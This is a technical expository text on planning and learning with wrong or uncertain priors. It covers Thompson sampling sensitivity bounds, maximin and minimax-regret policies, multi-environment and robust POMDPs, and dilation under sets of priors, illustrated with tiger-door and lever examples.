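Their hard case for a bad prior shows where the first formula comes from. Lever A gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + Δ under the true model and ½ − Δ under the other. Lever B gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ under both, so only A is informative. At first the agent pulls A only when it draws the true model, which happens in a fraction p of rounds. It needs roughly 1/Δ² pulls of A to tell the models apart, which takes about 1/(pΔ²) rounds, and each round spent on B loses Δ in expected reward. The total loss is about 1/(pΔ).

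A smaller Δ slows learning, but the total loss cannot exceed ΔT. The two limits are equal when Δ = 1/√(pT), where both are √(T/p). At p = 0.01 and T = 10,000, this Δ is a difference of 0.1 in lever A's chance of paying out.

The constants are very uncertain. Liu and Li prove that worst-case regret is at least about 4 for the bad prior and 0.7 for the good one. Their bound for the bad prior uses a Δ of only 0.035, at which an agent that always pulled the wrong lever would lose 354. The theorem therefore shows how regret grows as the prior gets worse, but it can't be used to predict a particular agent's loss.

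The proof uses the odds against the true model. Whatever the agent does, the expected value of these odds after the next reward equals their current value. An agent that starts with a strong belief in the true model is therefore unlikely to lose it. If p = 0.99, the odds start at 0.0101, and the chance that the agent's belief in the true model ever falls to one half (odds of 1) is at most 0.0101.

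Liu and Li compared the result with EXP4, an algorithm that gives each model a weight and shifts weight towards models whose advice has led to higher rewards. EXP4 doesn't use Bayes' rule, but if its initial weights equal the prior, its guarantee depends on p in the same way, up to logarithmic factors.

Under a uniform prior, p falls as the list of models grows. With 100 models, each has a prior probability of 0.01, and Liu and Li's lower bound still applies if the models share no structure. If they do share structure, for example when a few coefficients determine every reward, trying one action also gives information about others, and much better guarantees are available.

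### Small errors over short runs

A low probability for the truth isn't always an error. If one of 100 models really is chosen at random each time, the uniform prior is correct, even though the agent will do badly with some of them. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues studied errors in this other sense in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021). Nature draws the model from a true prior, the agent runs Thompson sampling with another one, and ε is the total variation distance between them. For average rewards between 0 and 1 over H rounds, the expected total differs from that of Thompson sampling with the true prior by at most

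2H²ε

The proof compares two runs in the same world, one for each prior, and couples their random draws so that they agree as often as possible:

1. As long as the two agents have the same history, they can differ in their next action only if their posterior draws differ. The chance of this is at most the distance between their posteriors.
2. Averaged over histories, that distance is at most 2ε, whatever the agents have observed.
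3. Over H rounds, the chance that the runs ever separate is therefore at most 2Hε.
4. Once they separate, the loss is at most H.

The doubling in the second step comes from conditioning on observations. In the earlier example of a building with two floors, learning the floor raised the expected distance between beliefs from 0.1 to 0.168, and no further evidence about the starting room could raise it above 0.2.

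At ε = 0.01 and H = 20, the chance that the runs separate is at most 0.4, and the loss is at most 8 out of 20. At H = 50, the bound on the loss is 50 out of 50, which is the largest loss possible. Counting only the rounds that remain after the runs separate lowers the bound to εH(H + 1), which is 4.2 at H = 20 and 25.5 at H = 50.

A Bayes-optimal planner has a much better guarantee than Thompson sampling. The argument behind Kara and Yüksel's bound shows that using the wrong prior lowers the planner's expected reward over H rounds by at most 2Hε. For ε = 0.01, this is 0.4 at H = 20 and 1 at H = 50. The planner's actions can change abruptly with the prior, but only where two plans have the same expected reward. This doesn't hold for Thompson sampling, because it doesn't choose actions for their long-run value.

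The factor H² is unavoidable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the difference can be about H²ε/2 when there are many more actions than rounds and ε is far below 1/H. For example, suppose one of a million levers pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, except for a special lever whose tiny payment encodes the number of the good lever. With probability 0.01, the special lever is itself the good one. An agent that knows this pulls the special lever in about 1 round in 100 and usually learns from it where the reward is. An agent whose prior omits this possibility never pulls it. Over 20 rounds, the first agent earns about 1.8 more on average.

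The first agent would do nearly as well if the 0.01 were a mistake, so Thompson sampling, unlike an optimal planner, can earn more with a wrong prior than with the right one.

### Algorithms outside the bound

The result extends to algorithms whose choice of action changes by at most n times as much as their posterior does. Simchowitz and colleagues call these algorithms n-Monte Carlo, and the limit for them is 2nH²ε. Thompson sampling has n = 1, and a version that draws k models and takes the action with the highest value in any of them has n = k.

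The condition excludes an algorithm that always pulls a certain lever if its prior gives that lever any probability of being the best. Changing this probability from zero to one in a billion changes every action, and the loss can be as large as the rewards allow, so no multiple of ε can limit it for all priors. The optimal planner also fails the condition because it switches actions at exact thresholds, such as 0.947 in the tiger problem, and therefore needs the separate argument above.

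The guarantee is weaker for algorithms that look ahead. Simchowitz and colleagues analysed a version of one, the knowledge gradient algorithm, which values an action partly for what it would reveal. With 20 levers and 10 samples at each of its two stages, n is 4,600, so over 10 rounds the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00001.

Looking ahead still greatly increased earnings in their simulations. One experiment had 20 levers, 10 rounds and 16 possible tasks, each with a different best lever. Four of the tasks had a probability of 0.225 each and the other twelve 1/120 each. With the correct prior, Thompson sampling usually began with one of the best levers for the four common tasks, and had about a 20 per cent chance of choosing the best lever for the actual task. With a wrong prior, it was equally likely to begin with any of 16 levers, so its chance was 6 per cent. The other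 four levers never paid much, but pulling them revealed the task. Thompson sampling never pulled them because they were not the best in any task. The knowledge gradient, which looks ahead, pulled them at once, and with the correct prior it earned much more than Thompson sampling did with any prior.

Another experiment tested what happens when an agent learns its prior from earlier episodes. Each episode lasted 10 rounds and used six levers in two groups of three, with a correlation of 0.9 between average rewards within each group. After 5,000 episodes of exploration, an agent that learned both the averages and the correlations performed close to one given the true prior. An agent that learned only the averages levelled off well below that. Both agents soon beat one with a fixed wrong prior.

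Simchowitz and colleagues say that their sensitivity bounds hold almost unchanged for Bayesian POMDPs, in which the unknown environment can include hidden states. The coupling argument doesn't depend on anything specific to levers. But learning the prior may be much harder, since the agent never sees the states whose frequencies it needs. Even for levers with rewards of 0 or 1, the number of episodes in their guarantee grows as 1/ε². If H doubles, the agent needs 16 times as many episodes to keep the limit 2H²ε fixed.

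### Priors over other players

A wrong prior can have lasting effects, even if the agent soon corrects it, when the environment contains another agent that learns. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019) tested this in 78 repeated two-player games with two actions per player. The agent considered ten possible policies for its opponent, always including the true one, and planned a few moves ahead. It played 100 rounds against randomly generated opponents and 10,000 rounds against opponents that tried to learn its behaviour.

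The researchers compared ten priors. One was uniform, and another gave almost no weight to a random half of the policies, to check whether concentrating the prior had an effect by itself. Four gave more weight to policies under which some measure of success was high, such as the agent's own payoff or the sum of both players' payoffs. The last four were computed by minimising the expected loss from planning against the wrong policy.

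*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) found that the prior made a significant difference to long-run payoffs against every class of opponent, even though the agent often identified the true policy within 3 to 5 rounds, and usually within 20. Different priors led to different first moves, which changed how the opponent responded and how the rest of the game went. The paper explains that a uniform prior is tempting because beliefs can change so quickly that the starting point seems irrelevant.

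In McDonald and Yüksel's terms, this loss comes from ending up in a worse situation. Some opponents in the study responded to a single deviation from an agreed pattern by playing their safest strategy forever. If cooperation earns the agent 3 points per round and this punishment limits it to 2, an agent that makes one wrong move at the start of a 100-round game loses about 100 points, even if its beliefs are perfect from the second round on.

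Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect of the prior, because the agent could find moves that brought the game back to a better path. In other cases it increased the effect. Two priors that lead to the same first move under a short horizon can lead to different first moves under a longer one.

The calculated priors consistently affected the measures they were designed for, and Albrecht and colleagues suggest that designers could compute priors automatically instead of choosing them by hand. Such a prior no longer describes what the agent believes about its opponent. For example, a prior that favours profitable opponents makes the agent start by playing as if it faced one, which can benefit the agent if the opponent adapts.

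### When the model is wrong too

A designer who is unsure of the prior is often also unsure of the transitions and the sensor. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) gives explicit bounds for all three errors together. It treats two cases separately. In one, the agent tracks its belief with the true model but follows a policy designed for an approximate one. In the other, the agent uses the approximate model for both, so each belief update adds a new error.

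They first bound how far an error in the model can shift the distribution of the agent's next belief. Without any assumptions on the model, this shift is at most the sum of the total variation errors in the transitions and in the sensor. They measure the shift more weakly than in total variation, by comparing averages of bounded functions that change gradually with the belief. Examples show that, in general, the bound must grow at least in proportion to the errors.

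A contraction condition makes the optimal long-run average cost the same for every starting belief. Under this condition, a wrong prior adds nothing to the bounds for average cost, but errors in the model still do because they recur at every step. With discounting, both a wrong prior and model errors add to the bounds.

Total variation causes the same difficulty here as with recorded starting positions. Replacing a continuous state space with a grid moves probability a short distance onto the grid points, so the total variation error may not shrink as the grid gets finer. Demirci and colleagues therefore measure transition errors by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their approach requires a sensor whose readings change gradually with the state. Under that condition, the extra cost of planning on a grid falls in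 proportion to the size of its cells.

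## Choosing a policy for a set of priors

The results on loss from a mismatched prior compare the agent's prior with the true one, but a designer often doesn't know how far apart the two are. Two zookeepers may disagree about which door the tiger prefers, or a handful of past runs may be consistent with any probability of "left" from 0.3 to 0.7. The designer can then look for a single policy that does tolerably well under every prior in the plausible set.

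### Maximin policies and least favourable priors

The most cautious rule scores each policy π by its worst expected reward over the set B of priors, and picks the policy with the highest score:

max over π of (min over b in B of V_π(b))

This is the maximin policy. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions on the worst-case rule. Statisticians call the version with a limited set of priors Γ-minimax, where Γ is the set and "minimax" refers to losses instead of rewards. The rule is ordinary Bayesian planning when the set has one member. If the set contains every distribution, the prior no longer matters, because a plan's value is linear in the prior and so its worst case is a single state.

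For each prior b in the set, V*(b) is the most any policy can earn if b is the true prior, so no policy can guarantee more than V*(b) across the set. The least favourable prior is the one with the lowest V*(b). John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy guarantees this lowest value if the agent has finitely many plans and may choose among them at random, and if the set of priors is closed and contains every mixture of its members. The problem is then a game against an imagined opponent who picks the prior without seeing which plan the agent draws. The agent commits to its policy before the first observation, and it might want a different plan if it solved the problem again later with an updated set of priors.

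### When the uniform prior is least favourable

In the tiger problem, swapping the doors changes nothing, so V*(p) = V*(1 − p), where p is the prior probability of "left". The optimal value is also convex. Mixing p and 1 − p in equal shares gives 1/2, so

V*(1/2) ≤ ½V*(p) + ½V*(1 − p) = V*(p)

The 50/50 prior is therefore least favourable among all priors. With a discount factor of 0.75, its value is 1.93, and the policy of opening a door after a lead of two sounds earns exactly that wherever the tiger is. Here an agent that uses the uniform prior gets the best possible guarantee without optimising for the worst case.

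The argument extends to any number of states if symmetries of the problem can map any state to any other. The log S bound is a similar result for a different loss, the KL divergence from the truth. The uniform prior minimizes the worst case of this loss.

The symmetry breaks if the designer is sure that p lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The least favourable prior in this set is 0.7, and the best policy for it opens the right-hand door after a lead of two sounds and the left-hand door after a lead of three. This policy guarantees 2.14. If p is actually 0.9, it earns 2.85, while the best policy for 0.9 would earn 4.78.

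Unequal penalties also break the symmetry. Suppose the agent makes a single move and cannot listen first. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100 if the tiger is on the left and −40 if it is on the right, and opening the other door gives a reward of 10.

| Action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right | Average at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open left door | −100 | 10 | −45 |
| Open right door | 10 | −40 | −15 |
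| Open left with probability 0.3125 | −24.4 | −24.4 | −24.4 |

An agent with a uniform prior opens the right-hand door and can lose 40. If p is the prior probability of "left", the expected reward is 10 − 110p for the left-hand door and 50p − 40 for the right-hand door. These are equal at p = 0.3125, which is the least favourable prior, with a value of −24.4. The right-hand door is better when p is higher than this, and the left-hand door is better when it is lower.

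### Why randomising helps

No fixed choice of door guarantees −24.4. Opening right risks −40 and opening left risks −100, but an agent that opens left with probability 0.3125 expects −24.4 in both cases. (This matches the least favourable prior only because the safe door pays 10 on either side.)

When the prior is known, choosing between two plans at random can't help, because the average of their values is never above the better of the two. Against a set of priors, it helps because the plans fail for different tiger positions. The opponent must place the tiger before the coin lands, and one of the two plans does well whichever side the tiger is on. The guarantee disappears if the opponent sees how the coin lands before placing the tiger.

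Planning for the least favourable prior isn't enough to find the maximin policy. At p = 0.3125, opening either door is optimal, so a standard solver might return "open left", which can lose 100. The maximin policy mixes optimal plans in the proportions that make the expected reward the same wherever the tiger is.

Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, give an example in which solving the problem separately for each starting state and mixing the resulting policies misses a better mixture. An agent starts in one of two states and acts once, for a reward of 0 or 1. Action a is best from one state and b from the other, and tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Two other actions, c and d, are not the best choice from either state, but tossing a coin between them guarantees 0.75. Brice and colleagues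 also prove that an agent facing n possible starting states never needs to mix more than n deterministic policies.

### Minimax regret

In 1951 Leonard Savage objected that Wald's rule was far too pessimistic when applied to raw payoffs, and applied it to regret instead. A plan's regret in a given state is the reward of the best plan for that state minus the plan's own reward. In the game with unequal doors, the best plan for each state earns 10, so regret is 10 minus the reward and the two rules agree.

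Maximin and minimax regret recommend different policies when some states are bad whatever the agent does. In the earlier example, one lever always pays 0.5 and the other always pays either 1 or 0, but the agent doesn't know which. With a discount factor of 0.9, never trying the unknown lever earns 5. Trying it in the first round earns 10 if it is good and 4.5 if it is bad. Over the set of all priors, the maximin policy is never to try it, which forgoes a possible gain of 5 to avoid a loss of 0.5. This policy has a regret of 5 if the lever is good. An agent that tries the lever at once with probability 10/11 has a regret of about 0.45 in either case, which is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve.

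For regret, the least favourable prior is the one under which knowing the state in advance is worth most. In the lever problem, this prior gives "good" a probability of 0.091, the threshold at which a Bayesian agent starts to explore. In the tiger problem, the least favourable prior is 50/50, and knowing the state in advance is worth 9.52.

But minimising regret isn't always safe. Suppose the unknown lever is either good or a trap that ends all payments. Leaving a good lever alone and pulling a trap both have a regret of 5, so an agent minimises its worst-case expected regret, at 2.5, by tossing a coin to decide whether to pull. A missed gain and a permanent loss of the same size count as equally bad. Adding a new option can also change the agent's choice among the old ones, because it changes the best result the agent could have had.

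### Searching for the worst prior

In the reinforcement learning version of the problem, an agent sees its state but doesn't know which world it is in. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014) proposed in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* that such an agent should plan against a worst-case prior over worlds. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* when such a prior exists and how to find it.

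They choose regret over reward because an opponent with an unrestricted set of priors can pick a world in which every reward is zero, and then every policy is maximin. They also separate two kinds of regret. The first compares the agent with somebody who knows the true world, and the second, which is the mismatch cost from the previous section, compares it with somebody who knows only the true prior. For finitely many worlds, the minimax theorem holds for the first kind but usually fails for the second. If the agent knows the opponent's prior before choosing a policy, it plans for that prior and the mismatch cost is zero. But if the agent has to commit first, the worst-case mismatch cost is above zero whenever two of the worlds have no optimal policy in common.

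One of their methods narrows down the worst prior by repeated cuts:

1. Take a prior near the centre of the region that could still contain the worst one.
2. Find the optimal policy for it, and calculate that policy's regret in each world.
3. These regrets define a plane over the set of priors. Discard every prior at which the plane is lower than at the current one, since the worst prior can't be there.
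4. Repeat with what is left.

With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume. The method needs an exact planner for step 2, which restricts it to small problems. For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues alternate small improvements to the policy with small changes to the prior that make the policy perform worse.

With two levers, unknown chances of paying out and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior was approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each lever, which puts only slightly more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). The parameters rose with the number of levers and with the discount factor, so there is no single worst prior to recommend. The levers always had identical priors, as one would expect from the symmetry.

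In sets of 16 randomly generated worlds, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. This was expected, since the minimax policy is defined as the one that minimises worst-case regret. In a more informative third experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained policies for worlds with five states and unknown transitions, then tested them for 1,000 steps under six different priors. The approximate minimax policy was the most robust across all six, although the theory does not guarantee that a solution exists for this continuous family of priors.

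### POMDPs with a set of starting beliefs

In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) solve the maximin problem for agents that can't see the state. Their motivating case is an endangered bird whose population is low, middling or high. Managers can observe only "low" or "high", and each year they either control feral cats or do nothing. One expert thinks a low population has a 60 per cent chance of staying low after cat control, while another puts the chance at 20 per cent. A third agrees with the first about the cats but disagrees about how often observers mistake a middling population for a high one. Each expert supplies a complete POMDP, and nobody has a defensible prior over the experts.

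Bovy and colleagues turn this into a problem with one POMDP and a set of starting beliefs. Each state in the new model specifies both the population and which expert is right. The correct expert never changes, and the agent never observes it directly. In the first step, the agent can do nothing, and the model draws the starting population from the correct expert's initial distribution. The set of starting beliefs contains every distribution over experts. With three population levels and three experts, the new model has 21 states. This method adds an unknown to the hidden state, as was done earlier with sensor accuracy, but the agent no longer needs a prior over that unknown.

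The translation also works in the other direction, so not knowing the prior and not knowing the model are the same problem here. Any such problem can also be rewritten so that the experts agree on how the world changes and disagree only about observations and rewards. The rewritten problem has to simulate every expert's world at once, so its size grows exponentially with the number of experts.

In all of these models, the maximin rule compares rewards across experts, so the experts must use the same reward scale. An expert who writes down larger numbers distorts the result even if their views about birds are the same as the other experts'.

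### Solving for the worst starting belief

With a finite number of moves, ordinary POMDP methods list every useful plan α together with its value α(s) from each starting state. Two linear programs then finish the job. One finds the least favourable prior b:

minimise v, subject to Σₛ b(s) α(s) ≤ v for every plan α

The other finds the probability y(α) with which the agent should draw each plan:

maximise v, subject to Σ_α y(α) α(s) ≥ v for every starting state s

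In both programs, the unknown probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1. The programs are duals, so they have the same optimal v. For the game with unequal doors, the first returns a prior of 0.3125 on "left", the second returns a 0.3125 chance of opening the left door, and both give v = −24.4.

The list of plans soon becomes too long, so Bovy and colleagues adapted a standard approximate solver called heuristic search value iteration (HSVI). HSVI keeps an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value, and explores forward from a given starting belief to wherever the gap between the bounds matters most. Its solution is therefore accurate for that starting belief but may not be accurate for others. The published tiger solution had the same limitation. The adapted version, AB-HSVI, recalculates the least favourable prior after each search and starts the next search there. It stops when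 the gap at that prior is small enough. If it runs out of time first, it still has a policy that achieves the lower bound.

The test used a version of RockSample with a discount factor of 0.95. The robot knows how many rocks are good but not which ones. Sampling a good rock earns 10 and sampling a bad one loses 10. The table shows results on a three-by-three grid.

| Good rocks | Best reward if the robot knows which | Reward if it is certain of the wrong ones | Maximin reward | Time to solve every case separately | Time for maximin |
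|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 16.3 to 17.7 | −1.4 to −0.8 | 15.6 | 20 s | 42 s |
| 1 of 3 | 15.9 to 17.6 | −0.9 to −0.4 | 14.2 | 44 s | 775 s |
| 1 of 4 | 17.2 to 18.1 | −1.4 to −0.5 | 14.4 | 44 s | 2,841 s |
| 2 of 3 | 23.8 to 26.2 | 5.7 to 9.1 | 22.6 | 164 s | 891 s |

The robust robot gives up a few points at most, because checking a rock reduces its reward only slightly. A robot with false certainty loses nearly all its reward when only one rock is good. But the comparison favours the robust robot, because the other has ruled out the truth. The table omits the obvious alternative, a robot with a uniform prior over which rocks are good. In theory, that robot's average reward would be at least the maximin reward if all the cases were equally likely. A designer would want to know how much lower its worst-case reward would be, but these benchmarks don't measure that.

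Computing time is the main obstacle. With one good rock among five, AB-HSVI had not finished after an hour, and its bounds were still 5.2 points apart. Computing time depends on the rocks' distance from the robot as well as the size of the problem. On a four-by-four grid with two rocks, moving them from beside the robot to the far corners raised the time from 131 to 1,589 seconds.

On randomly generated bird problems, the solver handled expert disagreement about observations more easily than disagreement about how the population changes. Within an hour it finished five of seven problems of the first kind, two of the second, and one when the experts disagreed about both. How the designer writes the model also affects speed. In five of seven RockSample problems, listing the cases as separate environments was faster than using one large POMDP with a set of starting beliefs, probably because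 the solver can drop an entire environment with one check once the observations have excluded it.

### Faster methods and hard limits

Brice and colleagues prove that, with a limited number of steps, this problem is PSPACE-complete, as is planning in a single POMDP. So an unknown starting state does not put the problem in a harder complexity class. This is because a few deterministic policies are enough, and a program can work through each policy one action at a time, storing only its expected reward from each starting state rather than the whole policy.

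Their practical algorithm works backwards from the last step. It builds up lists of the rewards that a plan can achieve from each possible start, and discards any list that another matches or beats for every start. On a small robot navigation task, it took 0.02 seconds, compared with 304 seconds for AB-HSVI. It also solved a RockSample problem with 574 states in 13 minutes, but that problem lasted only five steps, and the longest problem it solved lasted seven.

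Multiple environments do make some easier problems much harder. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) identifies which ones. Planning takes polynomial time when the agent sees the state and knows the model, but it is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees a label for each state and several labellings are possible. Planning without any observations is NP-complete with either one environment or several. The results differ because picking the environment at random and hiding the choice adds a hidden state to a fully observed problem. If the agent already has no observations, the random mixture is just another problem without observations.

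*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a much faster algorithm that does not guarantee an optimal policy. Its policies have a small fixed memory. The algorithm repeatedly finds the environment in which the current policy does worst and adjusts the policy to do better there. It uses what the environments have in common to find the worst one without checking each separately, so it can handle more than 100,000 of them. In one example, an obstacle is in one of three places. Each policy tuned to a single place hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two cases, while the robust policy has at most about a 2 per cent chance of hitting it in any of the three.

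### Robust POMDPs

In all of these models, the opponent chooses once, before the first step. In a robust POMDP, which Takayuki Osogami introduced in 2015, the transition or observation probabilities are uncertain, and most methods let the opponent choose them again at every step.

The difference can be large. Take the agent whose hearing is either right 85 per cent of the time or wrong 85 per cent of the time. If the type of hearing is fixed and the agent sees its rewards, it learns which type it has after opening a few doors. It can then average about 1.08 points per step by waiting for a lead of two. If the opponent can change the type before each sound, it can make the sounds worthless by tossing a coin to choose the type. The best average the agent can then guarantee is −1 per step, by listening forever.

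Designers accept this pessimism largely to make computation tractable. Finding the best policy against a general set of transition probabilities is NP-hard even when the agent sees the state. Most methods therefore assume "rectangularity", meaning that the opponent's choice in one state does not limit its choice in another. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how this assumption lets adapted versions of the standard algorithms work when the agent sees the state. Rectangularity also rules out the most common kind of ignorance, in which one unknown quantity, such as the friction of a floor, affects every state.

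Problems with hidden states remain hard even with this assumption. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that rectangular robust POMDPs with goals such as reaching a target or avoiding an obstacle are equivalent to games between two players who each see only part of the state. So no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent can reach a target with at least a given probability.

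A designer who already has a policy can ask the reverse question of how wrong the model can be before performance becomes unacceptable. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) answer this for errors in the sensor model in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*. Allowing a larger error can never improve a policy's worst case, so they can find the tolerable limit by repeatedly halving the search range. In the tiger problem, an agent that opens a door once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other at least breaks even in the long run if its hearing is at least 79.3 per cent accurate. As with rectangularity, the more pessimistic assumption makes computation easier. Their method runs in polynomial time if the error can depend on the history, but may take exponential time if the error is fixed.

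### Are worst-case policies too cautious?

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual objection to worst-case planning with a drone flying in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so planning as though it were an adversary needlessly reduces performance.

A related problem is that the least favourable prior reflects the agent's rewards and options rather than evidence about the world, so it is misleading to report it as the agent's belief. In the game with unequal doors, it gives "left" a probability of 0.3125. If the agent can listen once before opening a door, with a reward of −1 for listening and the usual accuracy of 0.85, that probability rises to 0.70, although nobody has learned anything about the tiger. The maximin policy then guarantees −4.8. With probability 0.85 it listens and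 trusts the sound, and otherwise it opens the right-hand door at once.

Defenders of the rule can answer that a single arbitrary prior is worse because, as Brice and colleagues point out, a good average under such a prior can hide very poor performance in one of the candidate models. This argument is persuasive when the candidates come from experts or data and the designer can't rank them. It is much weaker when the set contains every imaginable model, since the worst case is then usually one that nobody takes seriously.

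So the natural remedy is a smaller set. If the designer is confident that the probability of "left" is between 0.4 and 0.6, the maximin choice in the one-move game is to open the right-hand door, as an agent with a uniform prior would. This guarantees −20 without a coin. A coin is needed only if the set extends below 0.3125, and extending it further doesn't lower the guarantee, so the designer needs to know only whether the set includes 0.3125.

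Another remedy keeps a single prior but limits the worst-case expected loss. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed this in 1952. Suppose the designer has a 50/50 prior but won't accept an expected loss of more than 30 wherever the tiger is. The best policy is then to open the left-hand door with probability 0.2. Its expected reward under the 50/50 prior is −21, between the −15 of the uniform-prior choice and the −24.4 of the maximin policy. With both remedies the designer still has to justify a number, either the width of the set of priors or the loss limit, but both are easier to discuss with a zookeeper than an exact prior.

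Abate and colleagues keep the worst-case rule but choose more carefully among policies that tie under it. Several policies often share the best worst case, and a standard solver may return any of them. In their example, an agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one with a reward of 1. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is zero, so both actions yield nothing and are maximin. But the second is better for every other value of ξ. At ξ = 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the second action yields 4.5, compared with 2.9 for the first.

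They therefore require that no other policy does at least as well for every member of the set and better for at least one. When the agent sees the state and the set is rectangular, at least one maximin policy always meets this requirement, and finding it takes little more work than finding an arbitrary maximin policy.

Tie-breaking has no downside, so there is little reason to leave it out, but it only helps when there is a tie. In the lever example, never touching the unknown lever is the only policy that guarantees 5, so there is no tie to break, and the agent still gives up a possible gain of 5 to avoid a loss of 0.5. To change that, the designer has to switch to regret or rule out the priors that make "good" very unlikely.

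## Updating a set of priors as observations arrive

The maximin policies of the previous section are chosen in full before the first observation. An agent that replans after each observation also needs a way to update its set of priors. Usually, it updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule, which gives a set of beliefs.

### How the range of beliefs narrows

Suppose the designer of the tiger game knows only that the probability of "left" is between 0.1 and 0.9. Each sound from the left multiplies the odds of "left" by 5.67 under every prior in the set. The table compares this set with a wider one.

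| Lead of "left" sounds | Lowest belief in "left", priors 0.1 to 0.9 | Highest belief, same priors | Lowest belief, priors 0.001 to 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.997 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.991 | 0.9999 | 0.51 |

In the first set, the highest odds are always 81 times the lowest. The probabilities draw together only because they all approach 1.

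The time this takes depends on the smallest probability that any prior in the set assigns to the true state. To bring every belief in "left" above 0.99, the agent must hear four more sounds from the left than from the right if that probability is 0.1, seven more if it is 0.001 and eleven more if it is one in a million.

If the set contains every prior strictly between 0 and 1, the range of beliefs stays at 0 to 1 however large the lead. After a lead of ten for "left", a prior of about 1 in 34 million on "left" gives a belief of 50/50, and every other belief between 0 and 1 results from some other prior. Each prior gives the truth some probability and would converge on it, but that probability has no positive minimum across the set, so after any number of observations some priors still give beliefs far from the truth. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) calls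 this belief inertia.

### Dilation

An observation can also make a precise belief vague. Suppose X is a fair coin and Y is a coin with an unknown probability q of landing heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both and tells the agent only whether they match. By Bayes' rule,

P(X is heads | match) = ½q / (½q + ½(1 − q)) = q

and P(X is heads | no match) = 1 − q. Before the agent hears anything, every prior in the set gives X a probability of exactly 1/2 of being heads. Afterwards the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever answer the agent got.

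This is called dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out in 1993 which sets of probabilities are prone to it. In this case, a match is evidence for heads if Y is biased towards heads and against heads if Y is biased towards tails, and the agent does not know which way Y is biased.

Observations also widen the range of beliefs in the tiger problem if the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door and the agent knows only that its hearing is between 15 and 85 per cent accurate. One sound from the left turns the agent's belief that the tiger is there from exactly 0.5 into a range of 0.15 to 0.85, and a second sound from the left widens the range to between 0.03 and 0.97.

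Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose the agent can take 0.4 for certain or a bet that pays 1 if X is heads. Without the information, the bet's expected value is 0.5. With it, the bet's worst-case expected value is 0, so a maximin agent takes the 0.4. The agent would therefore pay up to 0.1 to avoid the information.

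Nor is dilation always temporary. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that it can persist in the long run in some models.

A different updating rule might avoid dilation but cause contraction, where the range narrows whatever the agent learns. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) uses this term and argues that contraction should be just as unsettling as dilation. Updating each prior separately rules out contraction. Each prior is an average of the beliefs it could lead to, so at least one observation must leave the top of the range at least as high as before.

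### When the agent rejects its own plan

*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) uses Daniel Ellsberg's urn to show how a maximin agent can change its mind. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. In this example, the probability of drawing blue is between 1/6 and 1/2. The agent chooses between two bets, each paying 1 if it wins. Before the bet pays out, the agent learns whether the drawn ball is green.

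| Worst-case chance of winning | Bet on red or green | Bet on blue or green |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| After hearing "not green" | 0.40 | 0.33 |

At the start the agent prefers betting on blue or green to betting on red or green, because it knows that exactly 60 balls are blue or green. Both bets win if the ball is green, so the choice matters only if it isn't. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't green, the known total no longer helps, and it wants to switch to red. The agent can foresee this from the start.

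In the tiger problem, changing plans partway through reduces the expected reward. With priors from 0.1 to 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.75, the maximin plan is still to open a door after a lead of two sounds, for an expected reward of 1.93. But after two sounds from the left, the lowest belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.78, and at that belief opening the right-hand door has an expected immediate reward of −14. An agent that plans again at this point keeps listening until it has a lead of three, which earns an expected 0.93 wherever the tiger is.

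The result is worse with the set of all priors. The range never narrows, so the agent faces the same problem after every sound and listens forever, for a total reward of −4.

### Committing to the plan

The simplest response is to choose the maximin policy once and follow it. The agent keeps the guarantee of 1.93, and a designer can easily enforce the commitment by storing the policy as a table. Both the agent and its imagined opponent commit at the start. *Robust estimation and control under commitment* describes this arrangement as the prevailing one in much of robust control.

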